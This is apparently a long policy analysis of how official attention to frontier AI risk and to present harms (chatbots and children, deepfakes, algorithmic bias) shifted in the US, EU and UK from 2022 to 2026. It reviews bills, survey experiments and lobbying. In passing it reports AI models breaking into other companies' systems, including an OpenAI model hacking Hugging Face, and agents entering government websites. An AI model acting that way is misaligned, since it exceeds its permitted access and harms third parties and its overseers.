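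SAFE is the only one that directly addresses the pace of AI. CAISI could require a developer to set and keep to limits on how quickly its models improve or on the resources it uses to build them. It could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Limits on resources would be easier to enforce, because an inspector can measure computing power. Growth in capability is much harder to measure, as the trouble with saturated tests has shown.

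The summer's incidents clearly shaped this draft. Its liability provisions would make developers answer for unintended actions their models take against third parties, as when models broke into other companies' systems. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems", and called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. The September letter to the Senate had asked for the same things, including binding standards, testing before internal use and a federal minimum. The overlap does not prove that the letter influenced the draft, but the sponsors said they were consulting safety experts.

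Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, but see the 18-month delay as its main weakness. At the rate METR measured in November, AI time horizons would double five times in 18 months, a 32-fold increase. By the time the rules applied, the models they covered would be very different from those that prompted them, though developers and a new regulator do need time to prepare.

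Federal proposals also moved away from overriding state AI laws. The June draft would have overridden state rules on AI development for three years, the July bill narrowed the override to three functions, and none of the December bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". It came a year after Trump ordered his attorney general to sue states over their AI laws. The shift may also have lost the FRONTIER Act its Republican support, since Obernolte, who led the July version, has not formally joined the new one. Trahan says she and Obernolte are still talking.

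The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, can reintroduce all three bills, but they will need Trump's signature or two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto. So far SAFE has one Republican sponsor and the other two have none.

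## Do present harms gain when frontier risk loses attention?

On 29 June 2026, more than three weeks before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, the House of Representatives passed a package of children's online safety measures by 267 votes to 117. One measure would require AI chatbots to tell users they are not human. Congress can evidently move faster on a present harm than on frontier risk. The second prediction, that present harms gain attention when frontier risk loses it, is more specific. If that is right, a perceived plateau should help people who campaign on deepfakes, discrimination or unsafe chatbots, because officials who stop worrying about catastrophe have time for other problems.

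### The distraction argument

In 2023, as frontier risk gained attention, critics said that talk of extinction was distracting governments from the harm AI was already doing. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public assesses risk, quotes *Nature* telling its readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Timnit Gebru, the researcher Google had fired, called the subject a diversion created by people who were investing heavily in AI. The argument also had supporters in the industry, including Nick Clegg, then in charge of global affairs at Meta, who said that current problems deserved full attention.

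Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restated the argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, leads companies to frame discussion around future dangers, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second is that these four effects distract governments from harms that AI causes now. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it was happening, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

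They mostly found other causes. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT can explain both the funding and the fear. Executives have long dominated policy debates in many industries, including tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. Frightening politicians about the future would be an odd way for a company to escape regulation, because frightened politicians tend to regulate. Newsom had signed bills on deepfakes, a present harm, and vetoed SB 1047, which addressed frontier risk. Biden's executive order had covered bias and fraud as well as weapons.

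Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported". Their reasoning about causes is persuasive, but their examples of legislation are weaker evidence, because a government can pass several deepfake laws and still have passed fewer than it would have without the debate about extinction. Uuk, a co-author who works for the Future of Life Institute, also has a stake in the answer. The group acknowledged some trade-offs. For example, a regulator worried mainly about bias might focus on cleaning training data, which might do little to prevent a catastrophe.

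### Three experiments on public concern

The best evidence on whether people's concern works this way comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. They recruited paid participants through Prolific, an online research platform, and balanced each sample by ideology and gender.

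In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February the main question was how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given problem. Hoes and Gilardi later decided that this "capability" question mixed up two things, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed ratings compared with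 the control group.

| | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,000 in the US | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | 4,800 in the US |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (weak evidence) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (weak evidence) | +0.07 (no effect) |
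| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (no effect) |

Reading about extinction made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause it. It did not consistently make them less concerned about present harms, and in February it made them slightly more inclined to think AI could cause those too. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected for the chance that some results would look significant by luck. The 0.42-point fall in May, the only result that favours the distraction argument, just missed significance after that correction. It did not reappear in a larger sample in June, but that sample had no British participants, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.

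Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. This fits the finding of Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, which they attribute partly to people's reluctance to think about death and difficulty in grasping exponential growth. If the public was never very concerned about frontier risk, a plateau would free up little concern for other issues.

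Many readers thought the experiments had settled the question. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites them as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi was more careful, saying that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'", and Hoes said that one discussion does not automatically come at the expense of the other.

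The experiments cannot show how officials divide their time. A participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a committee chair with one free morning has to choose a subject for the hearing, and staff drafting a bill on model testing have less time to draft one on chatbots. Hilgartner's model of competition between social problems is about this kind of scarcity, and it could be correct even if no voter had ever been distracted. Similarly, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but lists agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions. The experiments also measured the effect of adding frontier risk to what people read, whereas the prediction is about what happens when frontier risk loses attention.

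The results matter indirectly. If voters worry about bias, misinformation and lost jobs regardless of what newspapers say about extinction, legislators always have a reason to act on those problems, which would keep attention to present harms fairly steady.

### Searches, grants and policy in 2023

Swoboda and colleagues take much of their evidence on institutions from Grunewald's check in late 2023, after the spring's warnings about extinction. Grunewald found that Biden's executive order on AI had not neglected present harms and that foundations were still funding organisations working on them. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" had risen since the spring. In a statistical model, interest in existential risk had no clear effect on interest in most of the other topics. Copyright was an exception, with searches tending to fall when searches for existential risk rose.

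Grunewald thought the Bletchley summit's focus was only weak evidence that frontier risk was crowding out attention to present harms, because an international summit will naturally take up global dangers.

The search model assumes that no hidden factor drives both kinds of interest, which Grunewald admitted was unrealistic. A larger problem is that all kinds of interest in AI were growing in 2023, so the two subjects could have competed without either visibly shrinking. A better test is 2025, when frontier risk lost attention in Washington.

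### Meta's chatbot rules

On 14 August 2025, a week after GPT-5's release, the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz reported on an internal Meta document on how the company's chatbots could behave. It allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", produce false medical information, and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages on flirting with children after questions from Reuters.

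Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired a Senate subcommittee on crime, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg the next day to open an investigation. His letter, published by his office in *Kids Deserve Protection* (2025), demanded every version of the chatbot rules and the names of those responsible for changing them. One example in the rules allowed a chatbot to tell an eight-year-old that the child's body was "a work of art".

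The investigation began eight days after GPT-5's launch, when talk of a plateau was at its height. The timing fits the prediction, but the documents contain no evidence that the two were connected. In his letter, Hawley cited the Reuters report and the danger to children, and did not mention how quickly AI was improving. A few days later, he joined Brian Schatz, Katie Britt and other senators in a second letter to Meta. They wrote that children's wellbeing "should not be sacrificed in the race for AI development" (Chalfant, 2025, *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots*). If these senators had any view of AI's pace, they thought companies were moving too fast.

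Senator Edward Markey had also raised the problem long before GPT-5. In a letter to Zuckerberg dated 8 September 2025, Markey (2025) asked Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots and noted that he had made the same request in September 2023, when he warned that the company was "rushing out a product prematurely". Markey was therefore already working on chatbots and children in the autumn of 2023, when frontier risk had more of Washington's attention than ever before. Meta disregarded him. Two years later he could cite a leaked document and a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers said they had used a companion chatbot.

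Hawley probably would not have ignored the Meta document if GPT-5 had been a great success. The launch may have drawn attention to present harms in a different way, since the petition to bring back GPT-4o showed how attached some people had become to a particular chatbot. But that dependence would have been just as visible if the new model had been much better.

Hawley also kept working on frontier risk while he investigated chatbots. He held a hearing on chatbots in September, which Zuckerberg declined to attend, and on 18 September he demanded documents from other companies, as his office announced in *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*. Within two weeks he and Blumenthal had introduced their bill on federal testing of advanced models, which covered loss of control. In October they introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar companies from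 offering AI companions to minors.

### Laws on children and deepfakes

Congress did not need a perceived AI plateau to pass a law on a present harm. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024, when few people doubted that AI was advancing fast. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025, and when Trump signed it, DeepSeek's R1 had recently revived the impression of rapid progress.

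The states moved on chatbots faster than Congress did. On 13 October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, reports that state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a ban on companion chatbots for anyone under 18. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that the vote was unanimous and that the state could fine companies up to $25,000 per violation.

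Ambrose opposes many of these bills and attributes them to legislators' habit of trying to protect children from every new technology. On this account, the pace of AI has little to do with the bills. Legislators reacted to social media in much the same way, and Ambrose complains that many of the chatbot bills copy the age checks and bans proposed for social media.

The harms also had identifiable victims, which campaigns about loss of control could not show, and Birkland's work suggests this should matter. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws — while pushing for loopholes*, pictured Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose daughter Juliana was 13 when she started using AI chatbots and died by suicide within a year. McQue also reported that companies were trying to write state safety rules that would exempt some of their main products. A photograph in Roll Call's *Kids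 bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) shows a February 2026 installation in Los Angeles, where giant smartphones displayed 50 children who had died because of online harm.

Members of Congress added chatbots to an existing fight over social media. The House package, the KIDS Act, combined several older proposals with the chatbot disclosure rule. It left out the "duty of care" in the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, which would make platforms design their products with children's safety as a main consideration, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Senators Cantwell and Blumenthal urged the House to reject the package, arguing that two very different bills with the same name could cause confusion and benefit technology companies. The Senate had passed its own version by 91 to 3 in 2024. On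 5 August 2026 a Senate committee unanimously approved the act again (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). It was one of four children's bills the committee advanced that day, some aimed at chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

Two more bills show how widely the subject had spread. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) describes a measure that would make platforms remove deepfakes of people who have not licensed their likeness. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) reports that on 23 June Republican John Curtis introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which would set federal rules for chatbots that children use. Its lead cosponsor, Senator Adam Schiff, had introduced the MONITOR Act on frontier models in December.

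The House and Senate had not agreed on children's safety by 9 October, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). Present harms received far more attention than in 2023, but that attention did not lead to a federal chatbot law any more readily than attention to frontier risk led to federal legislation.

### The present harms that lost ground

Children's safety was the success story. Other present harms did badly in the same period, and the clearest case is in the European Union.

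The AI Act's strictest duties on uses of AI cover systems that help decide, for example, who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but on 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them as part of a "digital omnibus", a package that amends several digital laws. Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch told Euronews (2025) that the package was a "deregulate to accelerate" strategy, under which a biased model could deny somebody a loan without their knowledge or consent.

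The Parliament approved the AI part on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on 29 June. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the EU published it as Regulation 2026/1744 on 24 July and that it came into force three days later. High-risk systems sold on their own now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those built into products such as lifts or medical devices have until 2 August 2028. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members of the Parliament who steered the law through, said they were "pressing the pause button on the AI Act".

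If frontier risk and present harms had competed for attention, the rules on whichever lost should have weakened while the rules on the other held or grew. Someone who thinks they compete could argue that this happened, because the omnibus left the duties on general-purpose models unchanged. HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking* notes that companies hoping for looser rules on those models were disappointed. The law was also in its final stages in the spring when Claude Mythos Preview put frontier risk back on the agenda.

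Officials gave other reasons for the omnibus, saying that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready and that governments wanted to cut costs for business. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* traces the omnibus to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness and to a declaration of 8 November 2024 in which EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution". That declaration came a day before the first reports of trouble with larger models and seventeen months before Mythos, so neither a plateau nor a surge can have produced it.

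The same law that delayed protection against biased decisions also tightened the rules on another present harm, by banning AI systems that undress people in photographs or generate sexual images of children. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban to a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok. Michael McNamara, who led the work with Kokalari, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release that such apps "impact real people, overwhelmingly women".

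American and British officials also treated bias differently from child safety. In a December 2025 order, Trump attacked Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and called for a federal law to override state AI rules, but exempted child safety rules from it. The British government dropped bias from its AI institute's work but kept work on child sexual abuse. A fake nude image has an obvious victim, whereas a rejected loan applicant usually does not know that a model was involved, and bias appears only in statistics about many people. Politics also matters, because the Trump administration treated work on bias as an ideological project, and hardly anyone in either party would say that about protecting children.

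### The 2026 midterms

AI became a prominent election issue in the autumn of 2026. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) that candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. In the weeks before the vote, Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, Amodei had called for a slower pace, and the White House had created the Superintelligence Force. Concern about present harms and concern about frontier risk were therefore both at or near their highest level since 2022. Total political attention to AI had grown a lot, so the competition model, which needs a fixed total, does not describe that autumn.

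*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) judged that AI had decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups that favour AI safety did well, though, and industry groups did badly. Concerns about present harms and frontier risk may help each other here because both are directed at AI companies. A voter angry about electricity prices may have no opinion on loss of control, but the candidate they elect has less reason to defend AI companies when a bill on testing comes up. Campaigners on both kinds of risk had already signed the September letter to the Senate together.

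Candidates talk about what they think voters care about, so the campaign is better evidence of public concern than of what the new Congress will work on. In 2027, hearings on electricity costs could easily take time that might otherwise have gone to frontier risk.

### Substitution, joint growth or independence?

Counting hearings, bills and staff time by subject would be the best way to choose between the three possibilities. The decisions described so far allow a rougher comparison, which is clearer if present harms are split into two groups.

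| Period | Frontier risk | Children and sexual deepfakes | Discrimination and other high-risk uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Rose sharply: Biden's order, Bletchley | Some activity: Markey's first letter to Meta | Rose: Biden's order, EU deal on the AI Act |
| January to July 2025 | Fell in Washington | Rose: Take It Down Act | Fell: Trump revokes Biden's order, Britain drops bias |
| August to December 2025 | Low in Washington, with laws in two states | Rose: Meta investigation, SB 243 | Fell: EU delay proposed, Trump attacks Colorado's law |
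| 2026 | Rose sharply: Mythos, three bills in December | Rose: KIDS Act, state bills, EU ban on undressing apps | Fell: EU delay becomes law |

The idea of substitution, that present harms gain attention when frontier risk loses it, fits the evidence poorly. Child safety gained in 2025 while frontier risk was losing federal attention, but it kept gaining in 2026 when frontier risk came back. Discrimination lost attention alongside frontier risk in 2025 and did not recover with it in 2026. A perceived plateau explains neither pattern. Incidents and long campaigns over social media explain the first well, and the politics of deregulation explains most of the second.

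Independence fits most of the period best. Attention to present harms and attention to frontier risk mostly followed separate events and politics, often in different committees, as Baumgartner and Jones would expect of issues that specialists handle. Attention to both grew together in 2023 and the autumn of 2026, when alarm about AI was strong enough to draw in officials and voters who had not been following it. Concern about present harms also helped frontier regulation once, when worry about children and artists helped defeat the 2025 moratorium and so preserved the states' power to regulate frontier models.

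Present harms and frontier risk are most likely to compete in the last weeks of a Congress, when floor time is short. Representative Erin Houchin hoped to get an age limit for social media into a compromise on children's safety after the election, just when sponsors of frontier bills also wanted floor time. Children's safety and frontier AI had also become linked in bargaining. The House left any override of state AI laws out of the KIDS Act, but PYMNTS reported that senators were expected to reopen the question. A chatbot bill for children could then stall over a dispute about who regulates frontier models, even if every senator had enough attention for both.

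## Did perceived pace cause these shifts, or did elections, lobbying and incidents?

Whenever official attention to frontier risk rose or fell between 2022 and 2026, something besides beliefs about AI's pace was also changing. Five other causes could explain much of this pattern: party control, industry lobbying, competition with China, incidents, and officials' direct access to the most capable models. A pressure that was equally strong before and after a policy reversal may explain the form of the new policy, but it can't explain the reversal's timing.

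### Party control

Party control explains the fall in federal attention in early 2025 much better than perceived pace does, because Trump had promised to revoke Biden's order long before the first talk of a plateau. Party control also explains why federal officials abandoned work on discrimination.

A change of government cannot explain why federal officials began testing models before release in the spring of 2026, because the president had not changed. It also cannot explain the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws, since Republicans controlled the chamber, or Britain's turn towards frontier risk in 2023, which happened under a single prime minister.

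The American states offer a better test, because their legislatures all face the same technology at the same time. Babwah Brennen (2026) found in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that, by 1 July, 61% of states under full Republican control (the governorship and both chambers) had passed at least one AI law, compared with 69% of states under full Democratic control. In 2025 only California and New York, both run by Democrats, had passed laws on companion chatbots. In the first half of 2026, eight Republican-run states and six Democratic-run states passed chatbot laws or similar measures.

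Party seems to matter a good deal for frontier regulation and rather little for chatbots. California and New York had passed broad rules for developers of frontier models, and Illinois legislators had passed a bill that added yearly outside audits. Democrats run all three states. Perceived pace cannot explain the difference between states, since people in Texas and California were reading much the same news about AI.

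### Lobbying and campaign money

Lobbying explains the content of AI rules better than their timing. It helps explain why California's SB 53 required less than SB 1047, and why early federal drafts would have overridden state laws. But companies wanted light regulation every year from 2022 to 2026, including the years when governments were adding rules.

The best available measure of industry access is industry's share of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI. That share rose from 13% in 2017 and 2018 to 37% in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). It was 28% in the Congress before ChatGPT's release and 27% in the one after, then jumped when Republicans took control of both chambers. Committee leaders choose most witnesses, so the jump may reflect party control as much as lobbying. The shares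 of government and academic witnesses fell, while the share from other groups, including nonprofits, rose from 26% to 38%.

Companies also changed sides. Engine, a group that speaks for startups, reports in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar ones. OpenAI called the result a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard that everyone else follows. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that the company urged congressional offices in September 2026 to "act now" on a safety law. Congress passed nothing, so industry support was not enough either.

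Campaign money does not seem to have decided much in the 2026 midterms, where industry groups did badly. Lobbying may have its largest effect by keeping bills from being introduced, which would not show up in counts of hearings or votes.

### Competition with China

Competition with China explains why officials responded to DeepSeek's R1 by talking about chips and tariffs rather than model testing, and why Trump refused to slow down in September 2026. But officials cited this competition both when they halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and when they allowed them again in July, so it can't explain either decision on its own.

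Competition with China only partly explains Trump's shift on AI safety in September 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how he dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" early in the month and promised on 19 September not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. Ten days later he signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which committed participating companies to internal controls, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Because competition with China had not changed in those ten days, it cannot explain why Trump wanted an accord at all, though it can help explain why he preferred a voluntary accord to a law.

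That month, Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged to slow down, public alarm grew, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after its agents entered government websites. These events came so close together that nobody could tell from the dates which of them moved the White House.

### Incidents

Incidents explain the timing of many measures in 2025 and 2026. Senator Hawley opened his Meta investigation a day after Reuters published the company's chatbot rules. House members proposed a kill switch in July 2026 after an OpenAI model carried out a hack. According to LaCasse, the hack targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hawley later sent OpenAI 16 questions about it. Sources told the news site Semafor that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was the main motive for a bipartisan safety bill that Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were negotiating.

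No AI model had attacked anybody when Biden signed his order and Sunak held the Bletchley summit. The testing agreements of May 2026, Trump's June order and the first House draft also came before the Hugging Face attack. Incidents did not reliably lead to votes, either. In mid-September, none of the AI bills from Kennedy, Sanders and Hawley had a date for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills that month.

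Incidents are also hard to separate from pace. Rapid progress makes break-ins by AI models more likely, and people who hear of one then conclude that AI can do more than they had thought. Some of an incident's apparent effect may therefore come from a new belief about pace.

### Officials' direct access to models

The government's response in the spring of 2026 concentrated on cybersecurity, probably less because of the perceived pace of AI progress in general than because the National Security Agency could try Claude Mythos Preview for itself. Lack of access also helps explain Washington's reaction in August 2025, when some of the people asking about GPT-5's failure barely used AI.

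Access to frontier models does not by itself put their risks on the policy agenda. The American and British institutes were testing frontier models throughout 2025, yet US federal interest in frontier risk fell. In 2023, governments became alarmed before they had any specialised body to test models. Access seems to matter most when a model surprises its testers and they report to someone senior who is willing to act.

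In August 2026 the White House described its voluntary security framework to a handful of companies but did not publish the details. More than two dozen advocates asked for them, according to LaCasse, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued. While the government keeps the framework and its test results private, outsiders can't tell how much officials are responding to the results and how much to the general mood.

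### Does the public lead Congress?

Researchers can't control when AI seems to stall or speed up, so they usually study attention statistically. They check whether one group's interest rises at the same time as, or just before, another's.

The most relevant study of this kind is *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024), by the political scientist who examined the federal documents from 2016 to 2020. Schiff collected about 4.9 million public Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from January 2017 to December 2019. Schiff used keyword lists to mark which posts and articles discussed AI's economic promise, its ethical and social effects, or competition between countries. A post could fall into more than one group.

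Schiff then ran two kinds of model on weekly totals. The simpler one predicts a group's posts partly from that group's own recent pattern, and Schiff used it to test whether another group's activity in the same week improved the prediction. The table shows how much Congress's posting rose above its weekly average when public posts or newspaper coverage rose by one standard deviation, a typical-sized fluctuation. Results with a *p*-value below 0.05 are usually treated as more than chance.

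| Subject | Change when public posts rise | *p* | Change when New York Times coverage rises | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | +22.4% | 0.003 | +13.1% | 0.024 |
| Economic promise | +20.2% | 0.015 | +18.0% | 0.012 |
| Ethics | +13.1% | 0.149 | +13.6% | 0.079 |
| International competition | +3.7% | 0.733 | +3.7% | 0.736 |

The second model, which includes all three groups at once and uses their activity in the previous two weeks, gave a similar result. Public attention accounted for 9 to 10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, and Congress had almost no influence on the public.

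Schiff concluded that the public leads Congress on AI in general and on its economic side but not on its ethics. The ethics result is uncertain because Congress posted about ethics only 413 times in three years, which would make a real effect hard to detect, and the estimates for ethics and economics may not differ reliably from each other. There is better evidence that Congress's interest in ethics had another source, since ethics grew from almost none of its AI posts to about half, but only from 5 or 6% to 8% of the public's. The share of Congress's AI posts about international competition also rose from almost nothing to about a quarter, with no sign that the public was driving it. Advocates, academics and security officials are more likely sources of Congress's interest in both topics.

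These results give the first prediction modest support. If public attention to AI reaches Congress within weeks, a product that impresses the public can get Congress's attention too. But Schiff measured attention rather than belief about pace, and people can post often about AI while thinking it has stalled. The data end three years before ChatGPT and have no separate category for frontier risk, and the statistical models leave out elections and focusing events. The effect is also small, about one and a half extra posts a week across Congress.

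### Sweden and the European Union

European research suggests that officials may not follow public debate closely. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) drew on the theory that the news media influence which subjects people think about. They found 318 Swedish opinion articles published between 2000 and October 2023 that mentioned AI, and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three researchers sorted these by whether the main argument concerned a concrete near-term risk, a hypothetical or existential risk, or no risk.

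Of the Swedish opinion articles that Bruinsma and colleagues studied, thirty-one dealt with short-term risk and eleven with long-term risk. Both kinds increased after ChatGPT, and short-term risk increased more. That counts against the idea that discussion of catastrophe crowds out discussion of present harms, although it shows this only for opinion pages, not for government. Academics wrote the largest share of the articles, and politicians never wrote about long-term risk. One mathematician wrote four of the eleven articles on long-term risk, so a single author can account for a good part of a small country's debate. The study did not test whether the articles influenced Swedish politicians, and Bruinsma and colleagues suspected that the important decisions were being made in the EU.

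At EU level, *Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) combined automated text analysis with close reading of policy documents and media articles, organised around ChatGPT's rise and the introduction of the AI Act. The discussion of risk emphasised cybersecurity, education and AI literacy, regional inequality in computing power, and the consequences of risks that occur at scale. Extinction is not among these themes, though it was prominent in the American and British debates of 2023. Because ChatGPT's rise overlapped with the introduction of the AI Act, the study can describe how the discussion shifted but cannot easily separate their effects.

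*How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer, is more direct evidence against the pace explanation. The study, from the German internet research centre CAIS (unrelated to the Center for AI Safety), reports that the Parliament's narratives about AI hardly changed between 2020 and 2024, even after ChatGPT. Yet in June 2023 the Parliament voted for new duties on foundation models. Legislators can evidently change a bill without changing how they talk about its subject, especially when the bill is already before them.

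### Many bills, few laws

Official attention to AI, measured by bills and hearings, rose sharply after ChatGPT. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that members of Congress introduced 88 AI-related bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023. According to Stanford HAI, the number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 18 to 131 over the same period and was still 102 in 2025. That is a drop of about a fifth from 2023, much smaller than one would expect if Congress had lost interest when AI seemed to stall.

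Between 2017 and 2025, the subjects with the most congressional witnesses were general AI governance, with 113, and national security, with 74. Neither category separates frontier risk from present harm, so the counts can show whether Congress paid attention to AI but not which risks gained attention.

State AI bills and laws both increased from 2024 to 2025. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counts 634 bills and 99 laws in 2024, and 1,208 and 144 in 2025. Other trackers report different numbers of laws for 2025 because they define an AI law differently. Stanford HAI, which counts only laws that contain the phrase "artificial intelligence", found 150. Babwah Brennen's centre at New York University found 159, and Consumer Federation of America (2025) cited a database with 219. All of them report that most bills fail.

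| Measure | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI bills introduced in Congress | 88 in 2022, 181 in 2023 | *Local US officials' views* |
| Witnesses at congressional AI hearings | 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023, 102 in 2025 | Stanford HAI |
| AI bills that cleared House committees in summer 2026 | 11, of which none had reached the floor by 17 September | Saxena |
| State AI bills introduced | 191 in 2023, 634 in 2024, 1,208 in 2025 | *Local US officials' views* for 2023, MultiState for later years |
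| State AI laws enacted | 14 in 2023, 99 in 2024, 144 in 2025 | The same two |
| State AI laws enacted by 1 July | 121 in 2025, 109 in 2026 | Babwah Brennen |

The eleven House bills are the clearest sign of the gap between attention and law. Saxena published that figure in the month when alarm about AI peaked. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to postpone the recess until members passed safeguards. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, which are a present harm.

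Something similar had happened two years earlier, on 31 July 2024, when the Senate Commerce Committee approved ten AI bills with bipartisan support. *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (Mintz, 2024) described them as unlikely to pass that Congress because so little time remained before the election. AI seemed to be advancing quickly in both summers. Perceived pace may have helped get bills into committee, but which ones reached a floor vote depended on the calendar and party leaders.

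The subjects of state laws follow a different pattern from those of federal hearings. In the first half of 2026 legislators introduced more than 100 companion-chatbot bills and enacted 14. They also enacted 28 laws on data centres, many giving states more control over where and how companies build them, and at least six laws restricting health insurers' use of AI. Broad protection against discriminatory algorithms nearly collapsed, and Colorado cut back its own law. Babwah Brennen suggests that Trump's December 2025 order steered legislators towards child safety and data centres, which it exempted from federal challenge. Pressure from the order may also have reduced the number of states passing AI laws, from 39 by the middle of 2025 to 29 a year later, whereas an explanation based on perceived pace would have predicted an increase.

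### Nine episodes and three predictions

The table compares the main episodes with three predictions: attention to frontier risk follows perceived pace, present harms gain attention when frontier risk loses it, and policy windows favour proposals prepared beforehand. The marks are judgements, and a reader who weighs the evidence differently could change several of them.

| Episode | Attention follows pace | Present harms gain when frontier risk loses | Prepared proposals pass |
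|---|---|---|---|
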